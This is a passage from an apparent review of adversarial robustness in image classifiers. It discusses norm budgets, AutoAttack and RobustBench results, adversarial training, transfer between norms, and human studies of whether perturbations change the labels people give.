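They used three attacks on six combinations of dataset and undefended network, for a total of 18 settings. The L1 budget was 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet photographs. In each setting they tried caps of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 brightness levels, and chose the smallest that kept at least 95% of the attack's success without a cap. The table shows five of the settings.

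| Dataset and network | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | APGD | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

The selected cap was never above 32/255, and in 11 of the 18 settings it was 8/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success. That median is high partly because the selection rule guarantees at least 95% in every setting, so the finding that such small caps could meet the rule is more informative.

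On ResNet-50, with each coordinate's change capped at 4/255, an attacker who uses the whole L1 budget has to change at least 1,275 of the 150,528 coordinates. Without the cap, changing 20 would be enough. The capped perturbations also lie inside the L-infinity ball of radius 4/255, but their total change is less than 1% of the maximum that ball allows.

Shirian and colleagues measured the spread of a perturbation by its effective support, (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², which equals m when an attacker changes m coordinates by equal amounts. Across the 18 settings, the cap nearly tripled the median effective support and reduced the largest change by about 80%.

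A capped attack might look less concentrated because it uses less of its L1 budget. To check this, the uncapped attack was rerun on the images where the capped attack had succeeded, with an L1 budget equal to the amount the capped attack had used. On ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. Successful perturbations of the same L1 size can therefore differ greatly in how concentrated they are.

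The attacks had to apply the cap during the search to work well. When Shirian and colleagues clipped the fast minimum-norm attack's changes to 16/255 after it finished, it succeeded on 3.8% of CIFAR-10 images. When they applied the cap throughout, it succeeded on 91.9%. An attacker who knows the limit in advance can make up for it by changing other coordinates, while clipping afterward only removes part of the perturbation.

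In some settings the attack did better with a cap. On the ViT-B/16 network, a type of transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation also satisfies the uncapped budget, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without the cap. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images. In a similar case on ResNet-50, repeating the search five times raised uncapped success from 88.7% to 92.4% and halved the gap between capped and uncapped success.

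These failures also affect the percentages retained. At the selected cap of 4/255, APGD on ViT-B/16 retained 106% of its uncapped success but only 85% of its success at 32/255. The comparison with the uncapped attack therefore underestimates how much the tighter cap reduced APGD's success.

### Norms between L1 and L2

The formula for the Lp norm also works for values of p between 1 and 2. For a linear score with gradient g, the best perturbation under a limit on this norm changes each coordinate in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), if we ignore the limits on pixel values. The exponent grows as p falls towards 1, so the attack puts more of the change into the coordinates where |gᵢ| is largest.

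| p | Change to a coordinate with twice the gradient of another |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as large |
| 1.5 | 4 times |
| 1.3 | 10 times |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times |

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the value of p that best combines sparsity and smoothness in a perturbation. A sparse perturbation puts most of its change on a few coordinates, and a smooth one varies little between neighbouring pixels. They think both properties help keep a perturbation from being noticed.

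They attacked nine types of network on four datasets, with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Each network had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The same budget would mean different things for different p, so they set each budget to cut the network's accuracy to a third of its original value, for example from 90% to 30%.

They used two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness. One sparsity measure, the Hoyer measure, is (√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)/(√N − 1), where N is the number of coordinates. It is 1 when only one coordinate changes and 0 when all change equally. It uses the same ratio of L1 to L2 as the effective support in the previous study. The smoothness measures test how much blurring a perturbation or removing its fine detail changes it, and how well the slope around each pixel predicts that pixel's value.

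Duhme and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 for each network and dataset, then chose the p that maximized the lowest score. This p was generally between 1.3 and 1.5. It clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. It was usually higher for transformers, often 1.4 to 1.5, and varied more.

They conclude that the usual choices of p = 1 and p = 2 are mostly suboptimal, but their selection rule makes this result likely from the start. Smoothness generally rises with p while sparsity falls, so after the rescaling, smoothness is near 0 at the low end of the range and sparsity is near 0 at the high end. An intermediate value will therefore nearly always be selected. Testing a wider range of values could also change the best p. None of the five measures involves human judgements, so the study doesn't establish that people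 would find these perturbations harder to see.

The results at p = 1 are also hard to compare with the rest, because the attack algorithm changes there. Duhme and colleagues used APGD at p = 1 and a Frank–Wolfe method at all other values, since that method works only for p above 1. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the norm, they also ran Frank–Wolfe at p = 1.01, where the norm is almost the same as at p = 1. APGD changed more pixels than Frank–Wolfe for most networks, so part of the apparent effect of p near 1 comes from the algorithm.

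## Tests of defended classifiers at fixed budgets

Undefended networks barely resist the attacks in the previous section. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, included an undefended CIFAR-10 network for comparison. The network labelled 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0% of those attacked at either an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5.

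Researchers compare defences by their robust accuracy. This is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every perturbation within a fixed budget. In practice, researchers report the share of images that survive a set of attacks, which is an upper limit on the true figure. (Certified accuracy is a lower limit.)

### Adversarial training

The leading defences on RobustBench use adversarial training, which means training a network on images that an attack has altered. Madry and colleagues (2017) wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

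minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ max loss(θ, x + δ, y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the network's weights. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget problem from the first section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the trainer takes a small batch of images, attacks each one with projected gradient descent, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Old perturbations may no longer work after the weights change, so the trainer attacks each new batch from scratch. With ten attack steps, every update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

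The trainer must choose a norm and a budget before starting, because the formula's inner maximum is undefined without them. The choice can also change which classifier performs best. Suppose linear classifier A puts a weight of 1 on one coordinate, and B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 coordinates. On some image, the correct label leads by 0.4 under A and by 0.6 under B. By the rule for linear scores in the third section, an L-infinity attacker can cut the lead by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, and an L2 attacker by ε times their L2 norm.

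| Remaining lead | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| L2, 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Training against the L-infinity attack would favour A on this image, and training against the L2 attack would favour B. The training images do not determine which attack to use.

### How AutoAttack tests a defence

Many published defences were much weaker than their papers reported, usually because the tests had used a poor attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of these failures to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of the usual projected gradient descent attack.

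They replace the fixed step with APGD, which starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole norm ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can fail when a classifier's logits are large. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, softmax gives that class a probability of 0.87. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every label unchanged, but the probability rises to 0.999999998 and the gradient of the loss almost disappears. Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every coordinate on one published defence. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

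They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, before and after multiplying by ten. It is positive only when the label is wrong.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
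2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, also with nine targets.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and may query it 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The new loss, DLR, mattered more than the new step rule, which is used in APGD. Across 43 models trained for L-infinity, the best ordinary version of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. APGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with DLR. For models trained for L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

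### RobustBench and its budgets

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the *RobustBench* leaderboard around AutoAttack. They test every submission themselves, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

RobustBench took these budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true label. Any smaller budget would also meet this requirement, so the exact values, such as 8/255, are conventions. Several older defences on the leaderboard used an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, and RobustBench lists them alongside the others with a note.

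The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack can test reliably. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks that use randomness when classifying, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. The rule against randomness excludes randomised smoothing, even though smoothing can provide certificates.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4% in its own paper and 18.5% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had worked much better against it than the gradient attacks, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the defence's robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the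 gradient attacks.

### The best results so far

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model for each combination of dataset and budget.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
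| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models come from a 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues on a method called MeanSparse. The survey dates from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so better defences may exist that nobody has submitted. *VanillaBench* conflicts with *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10, but the two papers may have used copies of the leaderboard from different dates.

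On CIFAR-10, the network of Madry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. By late 2020, the best robust accuracies were 65.87% for L-infinity and 80.53% for L2. Progress has been slower since then, with gains of about 9 points for L-infinity and 7 for L2.

L0 has no comparable figure. Croce and colleagues named L0 and L1 attacks as possible additions to the leaderboard, but the four tracks that Bunzel found in 2026 all used L-infinity or L2.

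Small changes to the test can also change the measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out the FAB attack and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same design or, in about half of all comparisons, a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. On CIFAR-10, the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate in the L-infinity track and 3.5 points less accurate in the L2 track. Bunzel attributes the smaller drop in the L2 track to a weaker threat. But the ten most robust models in each track have nearly the same average clean accuracy, 93.65% for L-infinity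 and 93.80% for L2, so part of the difference between the tracks may come from which models people submitted.

### Why percentages under different norms can't be ranked

It is tempting to conclude from the table that classifiers resist L2 attacks better than L-infinity attacks, since 87% is more than 75%. But each percentage depends on its budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

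| L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% |

If the standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 were 4/255 instead of 8/255, the same classifiers would have a higher best accuracy under L-infinity attack, and it might exceed the best accuracy under L2 attack.

Neither of the two CIFAR-10 balls contains the other, so geometry alone doesn't determine which attack is stronger. The L2 attacker can change a single coordinate by half the brightness range, which the L-infinity limit rules out, but can't change all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 as the L-infinity attacker can.

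Robust accuracies at two budgets can be safely compared when one ball fits inside the other. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the L-infinity ball of radius 2.3/255, so a classifier's true robust accuracy is at least as high at that L-infinity budget as at the L2 budget. This guarantee does not extend to an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

Comparing norms by experiment requires trying a range of budgets for each. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) propose two rules for choosing the range. Training against the smallest budget should barely reduce accuracy on clean images. The largest budget should either greatly reduce accuracy even after adversarial training or change the images enough to confuse people. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, these rules led them to L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 32/255 and L2 budgets 150 times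 as large, from 150/255 to 4,800/255. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, L1 attacks and attacks that warp the image looked stronger than in the full results.

### An example: L2 64/255 beside L-infinity 8/255

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attack software that detects defects in photographs of manufactured objects. The software divides a photograph into patches and compares each with patches from a few defect-free examples. It gives the photograph a high anomaly score if some patches are unlike any in the examples.

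A revised version from 2026 adds a defence and tests it under both norms. The table gives the AUROC with four defect-free examples per type of object. AUROC is the probability that a random defective image gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 61.8% | 84.3% |
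| MPDD | 76.3% | 59.4% | 73.3% |

The L2 attack did much less damage, although its nominal budget was eight times as large. Khan and Krawczyk call an L2 attacker "structurally weaker" at comparable nominal budgets. In their view, the L2 limit spreads the change over all pixels, while the L-infinity limit lets each pixel change by the maximum.

We can test this explanation with the inequalities from the second section. The images have 448 × 448 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 602,112 and √n is about 776. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 size of up to 24.3. The L2 budget of 64/255, about 0.25, is 97 times smaller. If the attacker spreads it evenly, each coordinate changes by about a twelfth of one brightness level.

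The L2 limit doesn't require the attacker to spread the change. The attacker could use the whole budget to change one coordinate by 64 levels, eight times the L-infinity limit, or to change 64 coordinates by eight levels each. The L-infinity attacker can change all 602,112 coordinates by eight levels. The L2 attack did make smaller changes to most pixels, as Khan and Krawczyk say, but this was because of the size of the budget they chose, not the L2 norm itself. At an L2 budget of 24.3, the L2 ball would contain every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker, so an ideal L2 attack would do at least as much damage.

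The ranges that Kang and colleagues used support the same conclusion. Their ratio of 150 would pair an L-infinity budget of 8/255 with an L2 budget of 1,200/255, about 19 times the L2 budget in this test, even though their images had only a quarter as many coordinates. Khan and Krawczyk are right not to read their result as a special resistance to L2 attacks, but the result also doesn't show that L2 attacks are weaker in general.

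The two versions also show how much a result can depend on the attack, even with the same L-infinity budget of 8/255. The software doesn't provide a usable gradient, so an attacker has to train a stand-in network and attack that. The 2025 version used a linear stand-in and a single gradient step, which lowered the undefended software's AUROC on MVTec-AD from 97.6% to 59.7%. The 2026 version used a stand-in that predicts the software's own distances and took 20 steps, which lowered AUROC to 25.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

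### Does robustness carry over to other norms?

Some robustness carries over between the L2 and L-infinity norms, because every ball in one norm contains a smaller ball in the other. If a classifier keeps its label throughout an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, it also keeps it throughout the L2 ball of radius 8/255. But this radius is only 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. Experiments are needed to find out whether the robustness extends further.

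Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one type of attack with one maximum budget. They used L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, as well as two that don't limit the change in pixel values directly. The JPEG attack limits how much it changes the numbers that JPEG compression computes from the image, and elastic deformation moves pixels by small, smoothly varying distances. Kang and colleagues then tested every network against 32 attacks of these five types. Most tests used 50 attack steps, compared with 10 in training, so that a network wouldn't seem robust merely because the attack had stopped early.

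Networks trained against L2 attacks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks than networks trained against them, but better against all the other types. This held for every budget at which L-infinity training helped. Kang and colleagues take this as some evidence that L2 is the better norm to train against.

One possible explanation is the geometry of their budgets. They compared an L-infinity budget of 1/255 with an L2 budget of 300/255, and so on up to 16/255 and 4,800/255. On images of this size, the L2 ball of radius 300/255 contains the L-infinity ball of radius 0.77/255, so L2 training covered most of the L-infinity budget. But the L-infinity ball of radius 1/255 contains an L2 ball of radius only 1/255, a three-hundredth of the L2 budget, so L-infinity training never included the larger, more concentrated changes that an L2 or L1 attacker can make. A different pairing of budgets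 might have given a less lopsided result.

Training against one attack can make a network more vulnerable to others. When Kang and colleagues trained against strong elastic deformations, accuracy improved against them but fell against every other type of attack. They could see this only because they tested many budgets. They also warn that the elastic attack is hard to optimise and that even their longer search may not have found the worst deformations.

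Differences between the leaderboard models are a further sign that training for different norms produces different classifiers. According to Croce and colleagues, the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity fell much more on pictures of deer than on other classes, while that of models trained for L2 did not. The L-infinity models also tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified. Robust models of both kinds, particularly those trained for L2, often did better than ordinary models on images with blur, noise and similar damage.

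### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train against perturbations from several norm balls at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways, both of which attack each training image under every norm. The first trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss, while the second trains on all of them and averages their losses.

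Against any single attack, neither method produced networks as accurate as those trained on that attack alone. On MNIST digits, networks trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together were only about 50% accurate when the attacker could use any of the three. Tramèr and Boneh traced this partly to misleading gradients. The networks had learned to make the training attacks fail, so their training never included the worst perturbations.

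They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, more robustness to one norm must mean less to another. The two linear classifiers at the start of this section give some idea of why. Classifier A keeps the larger lead under the L-infinity attack and B under the L2 attack, so neither is best against both. Neither the proof nor this example establishes how large the conflict has to be for photographs. Some of the loss in the experiments may come from networks that were too small or training attacks that were too weak.

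When an attacker can choose the norm, the relevant figure is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. This share can't be higher than the lowest of the separate robust accuracies, and it can be much lower. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks and 70% under L2 attacks, the share it classifies correctly whichever attack is used could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

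### Distances between classes

If two images with different labels are close together, no classifier can be robust on both. Suppose their L-infinity distance is d. The image halfway between them differs from each by d/2, so it lies in both norm balls once the budget reaches d/2. It can have only one label, which is wrong for one of the two originals. (This uses the corrupted-instance definition from the first section.)

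Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distance between differently labelled images in several datasets. For the CIFAR-10 training images it was about 0.21, or 54/255. The balls around differently labelled images therefore do not overlap at any budget below half that distance, about 27/255, which is more than three times the standard budget.

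When the balls are separate, a classifier can be perfectly robust on these images by giving every input the label of the nearest training image in L-infinity distance. Suppose an attacker moves a training image by up to 8/255. Every image with a different label started at least 54/255 away, so it is still at least 46/255 away. The original image is at most 8/255 away, so the label stays the same. Overlapping balls therefore can't explain why adversarially trained networks make errors on the training images at 8/255.

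But a classifier also has to label new images, and one that copies the label of the nearest stored photograph often gets these wrong. The gap shows that a robust classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but not that any training method could find one that also works on new photographs. The 50,000 training images are also a small sample of all possible photographs of the ten classes, and adding more could reduce the smallest distance but not increase it.

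The gap also doesn't show that every image within the budget keeps its true label. It measures the distance from one photograph to another, and the true label may change somewhere in between, at an image that isn't in any dataset. If a picture of a cat is 54/255 away from the nearest picture of a dog, people might stop seeing a cat after a change of 40/255, or even 5/255.

The result is also specific to L-infinity, under which a single bright speck can put two otherwise identical pictures far apart. L2 distance is never smaller than L-infinity distance, so the measured gap implies that differently labelled images are at least 0.21 apart in L2. That is enough to keep L2 balls around them separate up to a radius of about 0.11, well short of the standard budget of 0.5. For L0, the gap implies only that two differently labelled images differ in at least one coordinate.

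## Experiments with human observers

Only people can tell us whether an image keeps its true label throughout a norm ball, so researchers have shown altered images to people and asked. Their questions are of three different kinds:

- Visibility: can people see that the image has changed?
- Similarity: do the two images look alike?
- Label: would people still give both images the same label?

If nobody can see a change to an image, the image keeps the same label. A visible change can also leave the label the same. For example, anyone would notice a red dot in the corner of a photograph of a dog, but they would still label the photograph "dog".

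### When people notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. They prepared ten patterns of change for each of three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a pattern step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original.

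In eight of the patterns, each step moved the chosen coordinates by one brightness level, up if they were dark and down if they were bright. The number of chosen coordinates ranged from one to all 268,203. The other two patterns followed perturbations from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The study recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

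If a norm matched what people notice, every pattern added to a photograph would become visible at the same size, as measured by that norm. The table gives the median sizes at which the patterns became visible, on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Norm | Photograph | Noticed at a smaller size | Noticed at a larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | Fast gradient sign: 1,068,581 |
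| L2 | Macaw | Projected gradient descent: 1,049 | Every coordinate: 4,402 |
| L-infinity | Cat | Central square, 101 × 101 pixels: 12 | Central block, 8 × 12 pixels: 35 |

L0 fails as well, since people noticed a pattern only once the change was strong enough.

Sen and colleagues then ruled out every other value of p with one comparison. If s coordinates each change by a, the Lp norm is a × s^(1/p), so for any p, two patterns with the same s have equal norms exactly when they have the same a. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes, but only at 62 when they were scattered. Colour mattered too. On the panda, the median was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values.

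People noticed a change to the central square of the panda picture at 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Every norm with p above 0 implies the opposite order, because changing more coordinates should make a change visible sooner. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

They also tried three alternatives to norms:

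- The earth mover's distance, which measures how far brightness values must move to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure.
- The distance between the two images' activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3.

None of them was constant across the patterns either. The norm with p = 3 came closest, though it still varied considerably.

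Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, appear to report the same experiment, since the photographs and the numbers of participants match. They add a misfit score, which is the largest median size at which people noticed a pattern divided by the smallest. A measure of size that matched human perception perfectly would score 1.

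| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| SSIM (subtracted from 1) | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Inception v3 activations (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw under L1. For the other two photographs the L1 ratio is √268,203, or 518, times the L2 ratio, so the extra 9 is probably a misprint.)

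L3 has the lowest ratio for the macaw and the cat, and L-infinity has the lowest for the panda. The L1, L2 and L3 figures fit a comparison between changing every coordinate and changing one. Participants gave up on about half of the single-coordinate trials without seeing any change, and the table leaves those trials out, so the ranking is rather uncertain.

The paper also gives two examples in which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 doesn't match what people notice. In the cat picture, people didn't notice the changed 8 × 12 block until the change reached 35 levels, but Inception v3 labelled the picture "lynx" from 20 levels. The budget therefore excludes attacks that people wouldn't see. In the panda picture, people noticed the fast gradient sign pattern at 4 levels, so the budget also allows changes that they do see. Raising it to include the cat attack would allow even more visible changes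 to the panda.

The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could return to the original at any time. A person who never sees the original would probably notice less.

Despite these mismatches, norms are the usual choice. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

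### Images within a budget that people label differently

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images within a given Lp distance of each other look alike to people. Two images can be similar in many ways, so instead of asking people to rate similarity, they had separate groups label the original and altered images. If the groups disagreed on the label, the images were clearly not alike.

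The study had 399 participants, 201 for L0 and 99 each for L2 and L-infinity. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. The networks were Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained models.

| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
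|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label. For L0, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand while watching the network's output, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. People were nearly as confident about the edited digits as about the originals, so they were seeing different digits rather than guessing.

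Two perturbations of equal L2 size can have very different effects on people. One algorithm made both sets of altered images for L2, starting from an image with high SSIM to the original for one set and low SSIM for the other. Every perturbation had an L2 size of exactly 6, but people's accuracy was 89% on one set and 57% on the other.

The L2 budget of 6 was 12 times the usual benchmark budget for CIFAR-10, and the L-infinity budget of 0.1, about 25/255, was more than three times the usual 8/255. The study therefore leaves open whether people's labels change within the benchmark budgets. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower budgets might preserve the labels, but they warn that attacks might then fail too. Attacks on undefended networks, however, succeed at the benchmark budgets.

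An experimenter who needs to know whether an image's true label has changed should ask people to label it. Sen and colleagues object that a test based on labels can't detect small changes, which people may see long before they change their answer. The objection is fair when the experiment is meant to measure visibility.

### True labels that change inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for perturbations that change the label people give an image but stay within the budgets that defences are claimed to cover. They call an image an invariance adversarial example if people give it a new label while the classifier keeps the old one. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's label but not the one people give.

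For each MNIST digit, the researchers' program looked for the closest image of a different digit, after trying small shifts and rotations to line the two up. For L0, it then grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only some of the clusters, so that few pixels changed. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. The program altered 100 digits for each norm, and the researchers also made some L-infinity examples by hand. They counted an altered digit as a success when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label.

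| Change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The jump at 0.4 makes sense for black-and-white digits. An attacker with this budget can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background around it to 0.4, which cuts the contrast from 1 to 0.2 and makes the stroke nearly disappear. The attacker can also draw a new stroke of brightness 0.4, which stands out wherever the background is still black.

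Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified defence. For 87% of the test digits, a proof guaranteed that the network would return the original label after any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On digits altered within that limit, the network agreed with people on 60% of those made by the program and 12% of those made by hand. The proof was correct, so the network kept the original label even when the changes led people to choose a new one.

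The labels of more robust networks differed from people's labels more often. Even networks trained to resist L-infinity changes below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than undefended networks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued that a network can have no ordinary adversarial examples within the norm ball and still make errors there, because the true label changes while the network's label stays the same.

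Digits are unusual because researchers test them at much larger L-infinity budgets than photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10 photographs at the standard budget of 8/255. They trained a network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then ran a small study in which people labelled attacked images that had fooled it. They estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, and that the other 10% no longer fit their original label.

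They also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with larger networks and more and better training data, and found that it levels off near 90% too. They estimate that reaching the human level by scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors.

Participants in Sharif and colleagues' study mislabelled 7–9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a 10% error rate doesn't by itself prove that the perturbations changed the correct labels. However, Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the errors to the perturbations, and they print the clean versions of several images for comparison. Their network failed on 26% of images, so if they are right, nearly two-fifths of its failures could be on images that people would also label differently.

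Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations fool people more easily when made against a robust network. The 10% estimate describes the images that one attack produced from one such network. A search aimed at people could find label changes for more images within the same perturbation limit.

### Do people share the networks' mistakes?

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that small perturbations designed to mislead networks also shift people's choices. A shift in choices is a weaker effect than a changed label, because a perturbation could make people slightly more likely to say that one picture looks more like a cat than another, even if they would call neither a cat.

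Another group of studies asked whether people can tell which label a machine gave. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people and machines on images as varied as television static, handwritten digits and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and varied a lot from person to person and from image to image. It fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the labels on offer. People may have been making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. We can't tell from either result whether a perturbation changes the label that people would give unprompted.

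In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that resist L-infinity attacks sort images into categories as people do. They took four ImageNet networks, all trained at a budget of 4/255, and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

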